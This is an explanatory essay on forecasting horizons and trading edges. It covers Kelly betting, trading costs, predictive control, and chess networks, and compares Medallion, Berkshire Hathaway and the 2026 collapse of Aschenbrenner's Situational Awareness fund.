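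These losses were small by the standards of 2007. Mackenzie reports in *Hedge funds reap June gains by piling into short bets* that systematic funds still gained 1.1% in June and 11.3% for the year. By early July they had given back about a quarter of the year's gains, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026). NPinvestor says one of Citadel's funds, which combines human stock-picking with quantitative strategies, avoided the sell-off and gained 3.1% in June.

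Different kinds of fund may be more alike than they look. Goldman counted three days in 2026 on which human stock-pickers, computer-driven funds and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8%, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). It counted none between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025. Three days are too few to establish a trend, especially in a year when so many funds had bet on AI companies.

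### How the other side finds out

Every winning trade needs someone to take the other side, and a dealer who keeps losing to the same customer will want to stop trading with them. Dealers who can identify their customers can check how the price moves after each one trades. If it usually rises soon after a particular customer buys, the dealer can offer that customer worse prices or smaller amounts, or refuse to quote a price.

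On an anonymous exchange, market makers can't tell which traders are informed, so they charge everyone. Suppose one trade in ten comes from someone who knows the price is about to move by 10 basis points, and the other nine come from people who don't. A market maker who builds a charge of 1 basis point into every price loses 9 on the informed trade and earns 1 on each of the others, and so breaks even. If half the trades are informed, the charge has to rise to 5. The higher charge drives away some of the uninformed traders, which raises the informed share and the charge again. The informed trader's profit therefore depends on uninformed people continuing to trade for their own reasons.

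An informed trader can disguise large orders by splitting them up and mixing them with other people's. This is fairly easy on an exchange, where the price responds to the combined flow of orders regardless of who sent them. It is much harder for a customer with a named account.

Bookmakers can quickly shut out a customer whose forecasts are still excellent. They commonly cut the maximum stake of customers they think are skilled, sometimes to almost nothing, and they don't have to wait for the customer to win. A customer with a 2% edge on even-money bets would need more than 20,000 bets before their average profit was three standard errors above zero. But the bookmaker can compare the odds the customer took with the final odds before the event. If those odds typically move by 3% in either direction, and move by an average of 2% in the customer's favour, about 20 bets give the same confidence.

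### When a government steps in

The Indian regulator's case against Jane Street began partly because the firm tried to protect an edge. In April 2024, Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, for hiring away traders who had run a secret and very profitable options strategy in India. *Sebi unravels Jane Street's 'sinister' trades* reports that the lawsuit and the press coverage caught the attention of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Sebi).

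Sebi calculated that Jane Street made ₹44,358 crore (a crore is 10 million) from Indian index options between January 2023 and March 2025, and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). That is a net profit of about $4.3 billion. In its interim order of July 2025, Sebi treated only about 13% of that profit as unlawful. Jane Street deposited that amount, and Sebi lifted its ban on the firm later that month. In September 2025 the firm was still choosing not to trade in India, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025).

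It's unclear who is right. Jane Street calls its trades ordinary arbitrage. It also points to two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by a department of Sebi, that reportedly found no proof it had moved prices to benefit its options (Mint, *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*). Sebi's lawyer told the appeal tribunal on 6 October 2026 that the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show it had not manipulated the market (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

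The appeal concerns only whether Sebi must hand over more documents. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*, and Sebi said its investigation was still under way. So after more than 15 months there was no final finding on manipulation.

A trader can attract this kind of attention without breaking any rules. Sebi's research found that 91% of individual traders in Indian futures and options lost money in the 2025 financial year, more than ₹1 lakh crore (about $12 billion) in total, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi's reply on withheld documents*. When that many voters lose money and a foreign firm makes billions in the same market, a regulator has a strong motive to look for wrongdoing. It can also bar the firm from trading before the dispute is resolved.

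### Which edges need replacing

Whether an edge lasts depends largely on whether it comes from a fixed piece of knowledge or a supply of fresh information. If the bettor's edge is knowing that the true chance is 0.60, each result helps rivals discover that number. Kelly's gambler with the private wire learns something new before every game, and past results don't help anyone guess the next message. That gambler can keep the edge without doing any research, as long as nobody else taps the wire, nobody cuts it, and others keep accepting the bets.

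Most trading edges combine fresh daily data with a fixed method for turning them into forecasts. Rivals can rediscover the method, infer it from prices or hire people who know it. Exclusive data or a stream of orders from badly informed customers can protect an edge for longer, as can a faster connection until someone builds an even faster one.

Without renewal, even a spectacular edge doesn't compound for long. Under Kelly's rule the growth rate depends on the square of the edge, so if the edge halves every three years, the growth rate halves every year and a half. A fund that started out growing at 66% a year and never improved its methods would only about triple its money, however long it kept going. With a half-life of ten years for the edge, it would multiply its money about 39 times. At a constant 66% for 31 years, the figure would be several million. (All these figures ignore market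 impact.)

Medallion was still earning exceptional returns in 2018, thirty years after it started. Either its methods faded very slowly or, more likely, its researchers kept finding new ones. A firm with 100 equally good signals that halve in strength every three years needs a little over 20 new ones a year to maintain its overall edge. An advisor that never updated its methods would lose its edge in the same way, and sooner if its rivals had better advisors.

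## When is it enough to forecast only the next step?

In a market without trading costs, an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate never needs to forecast more than one period ahead. Someone who bets once a day needs accurate odds for tomorrow and gains nothing from learning next month's odds early. This is the best theoretical argument that a short-horizon advisor could serve its user as well as a far-sighted one. The argument weakens when changing positions is expensive, though forecasting a fairly short way ahead is often still enough.

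### Why the next period is enough

Suppose an investor starts with wealth *W*₀ and multiplies it by *R*₁ in the first period, *R*₂ in the second, and so on. After *n* periods:

*W*ₙ = *W*₀ × *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ

ln *W*ₙ = ln *W*₀ + ln *R*₁ + ln *R*₂ + … + ln *R*ₙ

Kelly's rule maximises the expected value of this sum. The stake in period 5 affects only one term, ln *R*₅. That stake changes how much money the investor takes into period 6, but not the odds or the best fraction to stake in that period. The investor can therefore maximise the expected value of each term separately, just before the period begins, using everything known by then.

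The periods don't have to be independent. Suppose a team wins 60% of its matches after a win and 52% after a loss, and a bookmaker always offers even odds. The Kelly fraction is 20% after a win and 4% after a loss. A win today would improve tomorrow's bet, but the bettor's stake doesn't affect today's match, so the bettor has no reason to raise or lower the stake because of tomorrow's bet.

Jan Mossin and Paul Samuelson studied one-period rules like this in the late 1960s. Hakansson (1971, reprinted 2011), in *On Optimal Myopic Portfolio Policies, with and without Serial Correlation of Yields*, also considered returns that are correlated over time. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, gave a short proof of a very general version, in which the odds can depend on anything that has already happened in the market or outside it.

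In *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, Algoet and Cover (1988) compared the one-period rule with every other strategy that uses the same information, including strategies that plan many periods ahead. If a rival starts with the same wealth as an investor who follows the rule, the ratio of the rival's wealth to that investor's has an expected value of at most 1. At any given date, the rival therefore has at most a 10% chance of being more than ten times as rich. It is also virtually certain that no rival can keep pulling ahead by an exponentially growing factor.

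This makes early knowledge worthless in the idealised market. If one advisor gives each day's odds the evening before, and another gives the same odds ten days earlier, their users place the same bets and end up with the same money. An advisor may still need a long history of past data. Algoet and Cover show that in a market whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the best growth rate can depend on the whole past, and the growth rates of rules that use only the last *k* periods approach it as *k* grows.

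### Investors who still have to look ahead

The one-period rule works this generally only for people who value every doubling of wealth equally. Ferguson and Gilstein show what can happen to others with a coin of unknown bias. At first every bias is equally likely, and the investor can bet on heads at even odds. The first flip lands heads, which raises the estimated chance of heads to two thirds. The best stake then depends on the investor's attitude to risk, and sometimes on how many flips remain:

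| Investor | Stake with 1 flip left | Stake with 14 flips left |
|---|---|---|
| More daring than Kelly's rule | 60% | 98.7% |
| Follows Kelly's rule | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| More cautious than Kelly's rule | 17.2% | 3.3% |

When many flips remain, the daring investor bets more, because if the coin is heavily biased towards heads, money won now will multiply many times over. The cautious investor bets less, because a loss would also be evidence that the later bets are worse, and this investor needs money most when later bets are bad.

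Before the first flip, when the bet looks exactly fair, the daring investor with 14 flips to come should stake 97.3% of their wealth. Under a one-period rule, they would stake nothing. If they lose the first flip, they should think the odds are two to one against them, but still stake 11.7% of what they have left. They see every flip whether they bet or not, so they aren't betting to learn about the coin.

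An advisor that gives only tomorrow's odds therefore provides everything a growth-maximiser needs, but users who want to take more or less risk can end up choosing their stakes badly.

### What the result assumes

*Log-Optimal Portfolio Selection Using the Blackwell Approachability Theorem* (2014) lists the usual assumptions that investors can divide assets as finely as they like, buy or sell unlimited amounts at the current price, and trade for free. Ferguson and Gilstein also assume that the investor's bets don't influence later events. A large trader breaks this assumption, because one order's effect on prices can last into the next period.

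The investor must also be free to move the whole stake at the start of each period. Suppose one investment earns a sure 2% but ties up the money for ten days, while another earns a sure 0.5% every day. The first offers the larger payment, but the second compounds to 5.1% over ten days. An investor who can't withdraw early must forecast at least as far ahead as the next chance to change the stake, which may be years away for someone buying a factory.

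Trading costs cause a similar problem, because today's position affects the cost of tomorrow's trades. *Asset Pricing with General Transaction Costs* (2019) notes that a "myopic" rule, which considers only the next period, stops being optimal once the current position influences future choices.

*Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs* (Iyengar and Cover, 2000) describes an exception. In one example, three horses are equally likely to win, and each pays six times the stake. Without costs, a bettor who puts a third of the money on each horse doubles it every race. After a race, all the money is on the winning horse, and the bettor has to move some of it to the others before the next one. If every sale and every purchase costs 20%, the best split is three sevenths on the last winner and two sevenths on each of the others. Growth then falls from 1 doubling per race to about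 0.61.

The one-period rule works here because every race leaves all the money on the winner, however the bettor had spread it. The proof doesn't carry over to ordinary markets, where shares bought today are still in the portfolio tomorrow. Iyengar and Cover also warn against ignoring costs, because following the cost-free rule in a model where trading never stops leads to immediate bankruptcy.

### Aiming in front of the target

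Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, worked out how an investor should trade on several signals that fade at different speeds. Their investor maximises profit minus a penalty for risk, and would need only next-period forecasts if trading were free. With trading costs, the investor should:

1. Work out the portfolio that would be best today if trading cost nothing. This is the target.
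2. Forecast how the target will move as today's signals fade.
3. Take a weighted average of the present target and the expected future ones, giving nearer dates more weight. This average is the aim.
4. Trade part of the way from the current portfolio to the aim, and repeat the process in the next period.

Gârleanu and Pedersen call this aiming "in front of the target" and compare it to a hunter who aims ahead of a flying duck. *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (2026) gives a simple formula for a single signal:

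aim = target × *b* / (*b* + *θ*)

Here *b* is the rate at which the investor closes the gap to the aim, and *θ* is the rate at which the signal fades. If both are 5% a day, the investor should aim for half the position that would be best without costs. If *b* stays at 5%, the aim is 91% of that cost-free position when the signal fades at 0.5% a day, and 10% when it fades at 45% a day. The aim is smaller for a signal that fades quickly because most of the expected gain has gone by the time the investor has built a position.

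Gârleanu and Pedersen tested their rule on 15 commodity futures, including crude oil, gold and sugar, from 1996 to January 2009. They used price changes over the past five days, year and five years as signals, with half-lives of 2.4, 206 and 700 trading days. With their formula and inputs, the five-day signal gets about 15% of the weight it would have without trading costs, while the one-year signal gets 93% and the five-year signal 98%. Each day, the investor closes about 4.4% of the gap between the current portfolio and the aim portfolio.

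An investor who ignored costs had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 before costs and −9.84 after. Gârleanu and Pedersen also tried ten one-period rules, which traded a fixed fraction of the way to the current target each day. The best had a ratio of 0.46 after costs, while their own rule had 0.58. All the rules used the same forecasts, so most of the difference comes from how they traded.

The Sharpe ratios are probably too high, because Gârleanu and Pedersen tested the forecasts on the same years of data they used to estimate them. They also chose signals with very different half-lives, which favours a rule that treats fast and slow signals differently. The improvement may therefore differ in size in other markets, but the reason for it should still apply.

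The best way to trade also depends on the form of the costs. Gârleanu and Pedersen assume that an order's price impact grows in proportion to its size, partly to make the problem solvable, but the evidence favours growth with the square root of size. If some of the impact lasts into later periods, the investor should still aim in front of the target, but the first trade should be larger. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) considers a fixed cost per share and a cap on the position. The investor should then hold the largest permitted bet on a rise or a fall, and switch directly to the opposite bet only when the forecast passes a threshold.

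None of this requires forecasting very far ahead. With the inputs from the commodity test, about half the weight in the aim falls on the first 15 or so trading days. An advisor can estimate how fast a signal fades by checking how long its past forecasts stayed useful, without forecasting the economy five years ahead.

### How far ahead a controller needs to see

Engineers face a similar problem when they steer a machine through disturbances they can forecast only a few steps ahead. Many use model predictive control, in which the controller at each step plans the best actions for the forecast window, carries out only the first one, and plans again from the machine's new state. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* that, under certain conditions, the performance lost by using a short forecast window falls exponentially as the window gets longer.

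For example, imagine a boat that has to stay on a straight course. At each step, a random gust with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 pushes it sideways. The helmsman can steer back by any amount. The cost of each step is the square of the distance from the course plus the square of the steering correction. Applying the formula from Yu and colleagues gives these average costs:

| Gusts known in advance | Average cost per step |
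|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.448 |
| All of them | 0.447 |

Knowing only the next gust gives the helmsman 85% of the benefit of knowing them all, and knowing each further gust removes 85% of the remaining loss. Longer voyages therefore need only slightly longer forecasts. To keep the total loss below 1, the helmsman needs to know four gusts ahead on a voyage of 1,000 steps and eight on a voyage of a million.

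The forecast window has to be longer when changing course is harder. If the penalty on steering is 100 times as large, forecasting each extra gust removes only 18% of the remaining loss, so it takes about 12 gusts to remove 90%. Trading costs make an investor look further ahead for the same reason.

Yu and colleagues assume that the system responds linearly, that penalties grow with the square of the errors and corrections, and that the controller knows exactly how the system works and can bring it back under control. The result holds even if an opponent chooses the disturbances, as long as their size is limited. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) found the same exponential improvement in systems whose behaviour changes over time.

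Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, found that forecast errors about later steps add exponentially less to their bound on lost performance. This helps short-horizon advisors, because distant forecasts are usually the least accurate.

These guarantees don't cover decisions that nobody can correct afterwards, such as one that sinks a boat. Yu and colleagues leave systems with nonlinear behaviour or strict limits on what the controller can do as an open problem, and many important decisions outside engineering probably involve such systems.

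A short window also needs a good measure of where the boat should be when the window ends. In the method that Yu and colleagues analyse, the planner adds a penalty for the final position that reflects all the expected penalties from being there, including those beyond the window. In the boat example, this is 1.618 times the square of the distance from the course. Without it, a helmsman who planned one step at a time would never steer and the boat would drift further and further away, because steering is penalised immediately but being off course isn't penalised until the next step.

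### Prices as long-range forecasts

In a market, the price can serve as that end-of-window cost. Suppose someone can choose one of two gifts. Option A pays 3 a year for ten years, and option B pays 5 a year for three years. An advisor that compares only next year's payments picks B, which pays 15 in total, even though A pays 30.

Now suppose the recipient can sell either option at any time for a fair price, which here means the value of its remaining payments at an interest rate of 5%. After one year, each option is worth:

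| Option | First payment | Resale price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 21.32 | 24.32 |
| B | 5 | 9.30 | 14.30 |

An advisor that maximises marked value, meaning the payments received plus the current resale price, picks A. It looks only one year ahead, but the people who set the price have already considered the other nine payments. The growth theorem relies on prices in the same way, because an investor's return in each period includes any change in the price of their holdings.

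A fair price protects the user from a bad choice but doesn't provide an edge. If the user had to buy the options at fair prices, A would cost 23.17 and B 13.62, and both would earn 5% in the first year.

If the resale price is wrong, the advisor can make the wrong choice. Suppose buyers mistakenly believe that A will stop paying after two years. Its resale price after one year is then only 2.86, which brings its total to 5.86, so the advisor picks B. That suits someone who must sell after a year, but someone who could have kept A for ten years would have done better with A. A very large owner also couldn't sell everything at the quoted price, because selling that much would push the price down.

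Many decisions have no resale price, so an advisor that looks only one step ahead needs another way to estimate the long-run value of each position.

### Chess without search

Strong chess programs usually search through huge numbers of continuations before each move. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play without such a search. They used Stockfish, a leading search program, to score the moves in ten million games, and trained the network to predict those scores. During play, the network scored every legal move and the program chose the one with the highest score. The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level.

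The program compared only its next moves, but it scored each one by estimating its chance of eventually winning. Stockfish had produced those estimates by searching many moves ahead, so much of the looking ahead took place before the program played its first game. A player that looks only one step ahead can be very strong if it has a good enough long-range evaluation, but someone or something has to produce that evaluation.

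Later research also suggests that chess networks can look ahead internally, without a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) altered parts of the internal calculations of the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, and measured how this affected its preferred move. Altering information about the squares where pieces would land later in the best line of play had an unusually large effect. Disabling a single internal link that carried such information also made the network much less confident in the correct move.

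Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it analyzes several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly by position.

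In some puzzles, the network finds the right move partway through its calculation but then discards it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines these "forgotten" puzzles and argues that the network's learned preferences override its look-ahead in them.

These studies examined Leela's network, so they don't establish that DeepMind's works the same way. But they weaken the evidence from chess that looking one move ahead is enough, because a network that plays without an external search may still be computing what happens several moves later.

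## Do investors with long-range foresight do better?

The most successful long-term investor has made far more money in total than Medallion, but at a much lower rate of return. Long-range forecasts also provide little evidence of whether the forecaster is skilled or lucky, and even a correct one can take so long to come true that the investor goes broke first.

### Berkshire and Medallion

Warren Buffett took control of Berkshire Hathaway, a struggling textile company, in 1965. He turned it into a group that owns insurers, a railway and large stakes in companies such as Apple and Coca-Cola. It holds many of its investments for decades. From 1965 to the end of 2025, when Buffett stepped down as chief executive, its share price rose by an average of 19.7% a year, according to its annual report. The S&P 500 returned 10.5% a year over the same period, including dividends. At the end of 2025,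 Berkshire was worth about $1.1 trillion.

Medallion's published record covers 1988 to 2018, so the fairest comparison uses those 31 years:

| | Medallion | Berkshire |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return | 66% gross, 39% net | 16% |
| $100 with everything reinvested | $398.7 million gross (hypothetical) | about $10,400 |
| Total gain | about $105 billion | about $350 billion |
| Size at the end | about $10 billion | about $500 billion |
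| Worst known fall from a peak | almost 30% | 51% |

Berkshire's total gain here counts only the shares that existed at the start, because the company later issued more to buy other businesses. The same money would have earned about $65 billion in an index fund. The rest of the gain, about $285 billion, is nearly three times Medallion's trading profits.

Berkshire's returns have also fallen as it has grown:

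| Period | Berkshire, per year | S&P 500 with dividends, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1987 | 27% | 9% |
| 1988–2018 | 16% | 10% |
| 2019–2025 | 14% | 17% |

Buffett blames Berkshire's size for its lower returns. In 1999 he said that he could make 50% a year if he had only $1 million to invest, and in early 2024 he told shareholders that Berkshire had no possibility of "eye-popping performance". At the end of 2025 Berkshire held more than $350 billion in cash and short-term government debt, partly because he had found too few large investments worth making. So long-horizon investing also has a capacity limit, though it is far higher than Medallion's.

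### Why slow strategies can use more money

The square-root law of market impact explains part of the difference. Take the earlier forecaster with a one-day edge of 10 basis points in a share that trades $1 billion a day, and compare a second forecaster whose predictions are equally well correlated with the outcomes but look a year ahead. Prices typically move about 16 times as far in 250 trading days as in one, so the second forecaster expects to gain about 158 basis points per bet. The best order size grows with the square of that gain. Counting only the cost of buying:

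| | One day ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | $5.1 million | $1.3 billion |
| Orders a year | 250 | 1 |
| Profit a year | $425,000 | $6.7 million |
| Profit as a share of the position | 8.3% | 0.5% |

The year-ahead forecaster makes 16 times as much money as the one-day forecaster, but needs 250 times as much capital. This assumes they are equally skilled, which is generous to the year-ahead forecaster. But because profit rises with the cube of skill, the year-ahead forecaster could match the one-day forecaster's profit with only about 40% of the skill.

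An order for $1.3 billion is more than a day's trading in this share, so the buyer would have to spread it over several weeks. The buyer can do that with a forecast that lasts a year, but not with one that expires tomorrow. Berkshire spent about $36 billion on Apple shares between 2016 and 2018, which was around 1% of all trading in Apple over those three years. It can also buy whole companies by negotiating with their owners, and daily trading volume doesn't limit those purchases.

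### Proving skill takes decades

Suppose a forecaster makes one even-money bet a year and wins 60% of the time. The forecaster's edge is 20%, more than 13 times that of the bettor who wins 50.75% of the time. But a forecaster who bets the Kelly fraction grows their wealth by only about 2% a year, because they bet so rarely.

It also takes a very long time to show that the edge exists. A common standard is that someone with no skill should have at most a 5% chance of doing as well. For a forecaster with a true hit rate *p*, the expected record first meets that standard after about this many bets:

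*N* = (1.645 × 0.5 / (*p* − 0.5))²

Luck alone produces a result more than 1.645 standard errors above chance only 5% of the time. With *p* = 0.60, the forecaster who bets once a year needs 68 bets, or 68 years. With *p* = 0.5075, the forecaster who bets 100 times a day needs about 12,000 bets, which takes less than six months. Even then, each has only about an even chance of passing the test. For an 80% chance, the first needs about 150 bets, or 150 years, and the second needs about 27,500 bets.

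Someone choosing among many advisors must also allow for unskilled ones who pass by luck. Another six months of forecasts would expose most of them at short horizons, but repeating the test for a long-horizon advisor would take another lifetime. Making many long-range bets at once would help if the bets were independent, but investors with one big idea about the future tend to hold shares that rise and fall together.

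Buffett wrote in his letter for 2022 that Berkshire's results came from "about a dozen truly good decisions", or about one every five years. Luck is not a good explanation for returns as large as Berkshire's, but they may not show much forecasting skill either. In *Buffett's Alpha*, Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2018) found that Berkshire had favoured cheap, safe and profitable companies and used leverage of about 1.7 to 1. Once they accounted for those habits, they could not distinguish its remaining advantage from zero. Choosing good businesses at low prices and holding them for decades requires judgement and patience, but not a detailed picture of the world in 2050.

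### How fast forecasting skill fades

Weather forecasters can check their work every day, so they have the best evidence on how accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration says a five-day forecast is right about 90% of the time, a seven-day forecast about 80%, and a ten-day forecast only about half the time. Forecasts improve slowly. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report a gain of about one day of useful range per decade.

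Political forecasts lose accuracy over years rather than days. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. He and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts did best on questions about the next year and that their accuracy approached chance at three to five years. Better forecasters can predict further ahead. In a later tournament run for US intelligence, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead.

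Some things stay predictable for much longer. Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about subjects that change slowly, 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

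Long-range foresight probably exists in some areas, and success at short-range forecasting is a reasonable clue to which ones. But a correct forecast of a slow trend makes an investor money only if the price doesn't already reflect the trend and adjusts before the investor is forced to sell.

### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very rapid progress in AI. Later that year he launched a hedge fund of the same name. He expected AI to need enormous numbers of chips, data centres and power stations, so the fund bought shares in companies that supply them. It also bet against software companies that he thought AI would damage.

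By the end of June 2026 the fund had gained 439% for the year, according to Reuters' *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout*. In July it lost 67%.

At the start of July, the fund held $160 of shares and had sold short another $100 for every $100 of its own money, according to Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors. The short positions should have cushioned a fall in AI shares, but the shares it had sold short didn't fall nearly enough. SK Hynix and Kioxia, two memory-chip makers that the fund owned, dropped by 55 to 65%, while Micron, a rival it had bet against, dropped by only about 30%. Some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%, so the fund lost money on both its holdings and its short positions, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*.

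Losses like these raise a fund's leverage even if it makes no trades. For illustration, suppose the $160 of shares falls by 25% and the $100 of shorted shares rises by 10%. The fund loses $50 and has $50 left. Its long and short positions together have gone from 2.6 to 4.6 times its own money. This might be why some reports, such as Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* (2026), put its leverage at about four.

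The fund then had to raise cash to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, Wall Street Journal). It looked for buyers for its stake in the AI company Anthropic, offering a 20% discount and setting a 12-hour deadline, while separately negotiating a much larger sale with Ken Griffin's firm Citadel and its rival Millennium. It could offer the Anthropic stake only to existing shareholders because Anthropic had to approve any transfer, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*. In the end, the fund kept the Anthropic stake and sold most of its public shares to Citadel.

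Citadel bought most of the fund's $16 billion of public holdings in less than 24 hours, at a 10% discount. Over the following week or so, SK Hynix rose 19%, SanDisk 33% and CoreWeave 47%. Citadel's main fund was roughly flat for July before the deal and finished the month up 5.9%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Griffin told investors that Citadel had shed more than 80% of the portfolio's risk within weeks, according to CNBC reporting cited in Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*. Citadel made money on Aschenbrenner's shares without having to predict where AI would be in 2028.

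Reports of the fund's size differ widely. CNBC put its peak at $45 billion, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The Wall Street Journal said it managed "well over $20 billion", and Reuters said about $20 billion. Borrowed money probably explains most of the gap, since a German article, *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), says the larger figure includes loans and private investments. Reuters reported that about $10 billion remained after the sale.

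The fund came close to ruin but survived. At the end of July, it was still up 80% for the year (Sen and Saini, Reuters, 2026), and at the end of September it was up 88.5% (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, 2026). Someone who invested at the launch would still have had more than 5 times their money after July, down from about 16 times in June. An investor who joined at the end of June would have had 33 cents left of each dollar and would need a 200% gain to break even.

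Jane Street had invested in the fund and shared in the July losses. But according to one of Hedgeweek's sources, its own trading had already brought in more than $40 billion in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

### How a correct forecast can ruin its owner

Shleifer and Vishny described this danger in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). In their model, professional traders know an asset's true value, but most of their money belongs to outside investors who don't. When less informed people push the price further below that value, the traders lose money. Their investors can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they withdraw some of what remains. The traders must then sell when the asset is cheapest.

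The model describes the money a fund has left with a simple formula:

*F*₂ = *F*₁ − *a* × *D*₁ × (1 − *p*₂/*p*₁)

Here *F*₁ is the fund's starting money, *D*₁ is the part it invests, and the price goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂. If *a* is 1, the fund shrinks only by the loss on its investment. If *a* is higher, investors react to the loss by withdrawing money. Suppose a fund puts all its $80 million into a share that costs $80 and will eventually be worth $100, but the price first falls to $60. If *a* is 1, the fund still has $60 million. If *a* is 2, investors withdraw $20 million, so the fund has to sell a third of its shares at $60 and is left with $40 million.

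Lenders can force a sale in the same way. Suppose nobody withdraws money, but the fund has borrowed, and when the price reaches $60 its lenders make it return to its original leverage. Ignoring interest and market impact, the results are:

| Leverage | Fund's own money at $60 | Fund's own money at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $100 million |
| 2 to 1 | $40 million | $93 million |
| 3 to 1 | $20 million | $60 million |
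| 4 to 1 | nothing | nothing |

The forecast was right in every row. Without borrowing, the fund gains 25%. At 3 to 1 leverage, it loses 25% because it sells two thirds of its shares at the bottom. At 4 to 1, it fails before the price recovers. If the price had gone straight to $100, 4 to 1 leverage would have doubled the fund's money.

Short-horizon traders also face this risk, as quantitative funds found in August 2007, but a long-horizon investor is exposed for much longer on each bet. If a share is expected to beat the market by 10% a year and has an annual volatility of 30%, its expected advantage in a typical month is less than 1%, while its normal swing is almost 9%. An investor who needs five years for the forecast to come true will probably see several large losses before then.

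Rivals can also make matters worse by trading against someone they know is in trouble. Sen and Saini reported that Aschenbrenner complained of adverse trading in shares that people associated with his fund, and compared it to "a bank run". Slow investors are easier to target because American funds must publish many of their holdings every quarter. A six-week-old list may still be quite accurate for a fund that holds shares for years, but it is of little use for targeting one that changes its portfolio every week.

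Berkshire shows how a long-horizon investor can survive being wrong for a while. Its shares fell by 59% between March 1973 and January 1975. Anyone who had borrowed a dollar for each dollar of their own to buy them at the peak would have lost everything, even though the shares have since risen almost 20,000-fold. Berkshire itself was safer because shareholders can't withdraw money from the company; they can only sell their shares to someone else. Much of its leverage also comes from insurance premiums, which it can invest until customers make claims, so no bank can demand that money back when share prices fall.

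Aschenbrenner drew a similar lesson and removed all the fund's leverage after July. According to Mint, he wrote in November that the fund "should never have been at risk", though he thought a fall of 50% or more would have been normal. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that he has since explored relaunching the fund with borrowed money again.

### Was Aschenbrenner right about AI?

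It's too early to say. Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions have done well. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with foreseeing models that spend much longer working on a problem, a few months before OpenAI released the first prominent one. The Decoder notes that the construction boom he expected is also happening. These are reasons to take him seriously, but both forecasts were about the next year or two, and his most important ones look further ahead.

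Aschenbrenner now expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026). His forecast for Anthropic's revenue can be checked sooner. He thinks it could be running at $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter restrictions. Analysts expect about $130 billion for the whole of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, because a fast-growing company's revenue rate in December is higher than its average for the year, but that probably can't explain a ninefold gap.

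Share prices haven't shown whether the thesis is right either, despite the crash in July and the rebound in August. AI shares fell again in October, and every holding that the fund had disclosed for the end of September lost value, although nobody outside the fund knows whether it had kept them (CNBC's analysis, reported in NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026)). The fund's profits are weak evidence too, because most of its dozens of positions depended on the same idea. Its record therefore looks more like one very large bet than a long series of successful forecasts.

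## Have AI systems turned small forecasting edges into money?

For decades, trading firms have used software that learns from data. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are newer to forecasting and can estimate the chance of almost any event after reading about it online. One person has probably made about $2 million by betting with their help, but most LLMs that have traded on their own in public have lost money.

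### From $35 to $2 million

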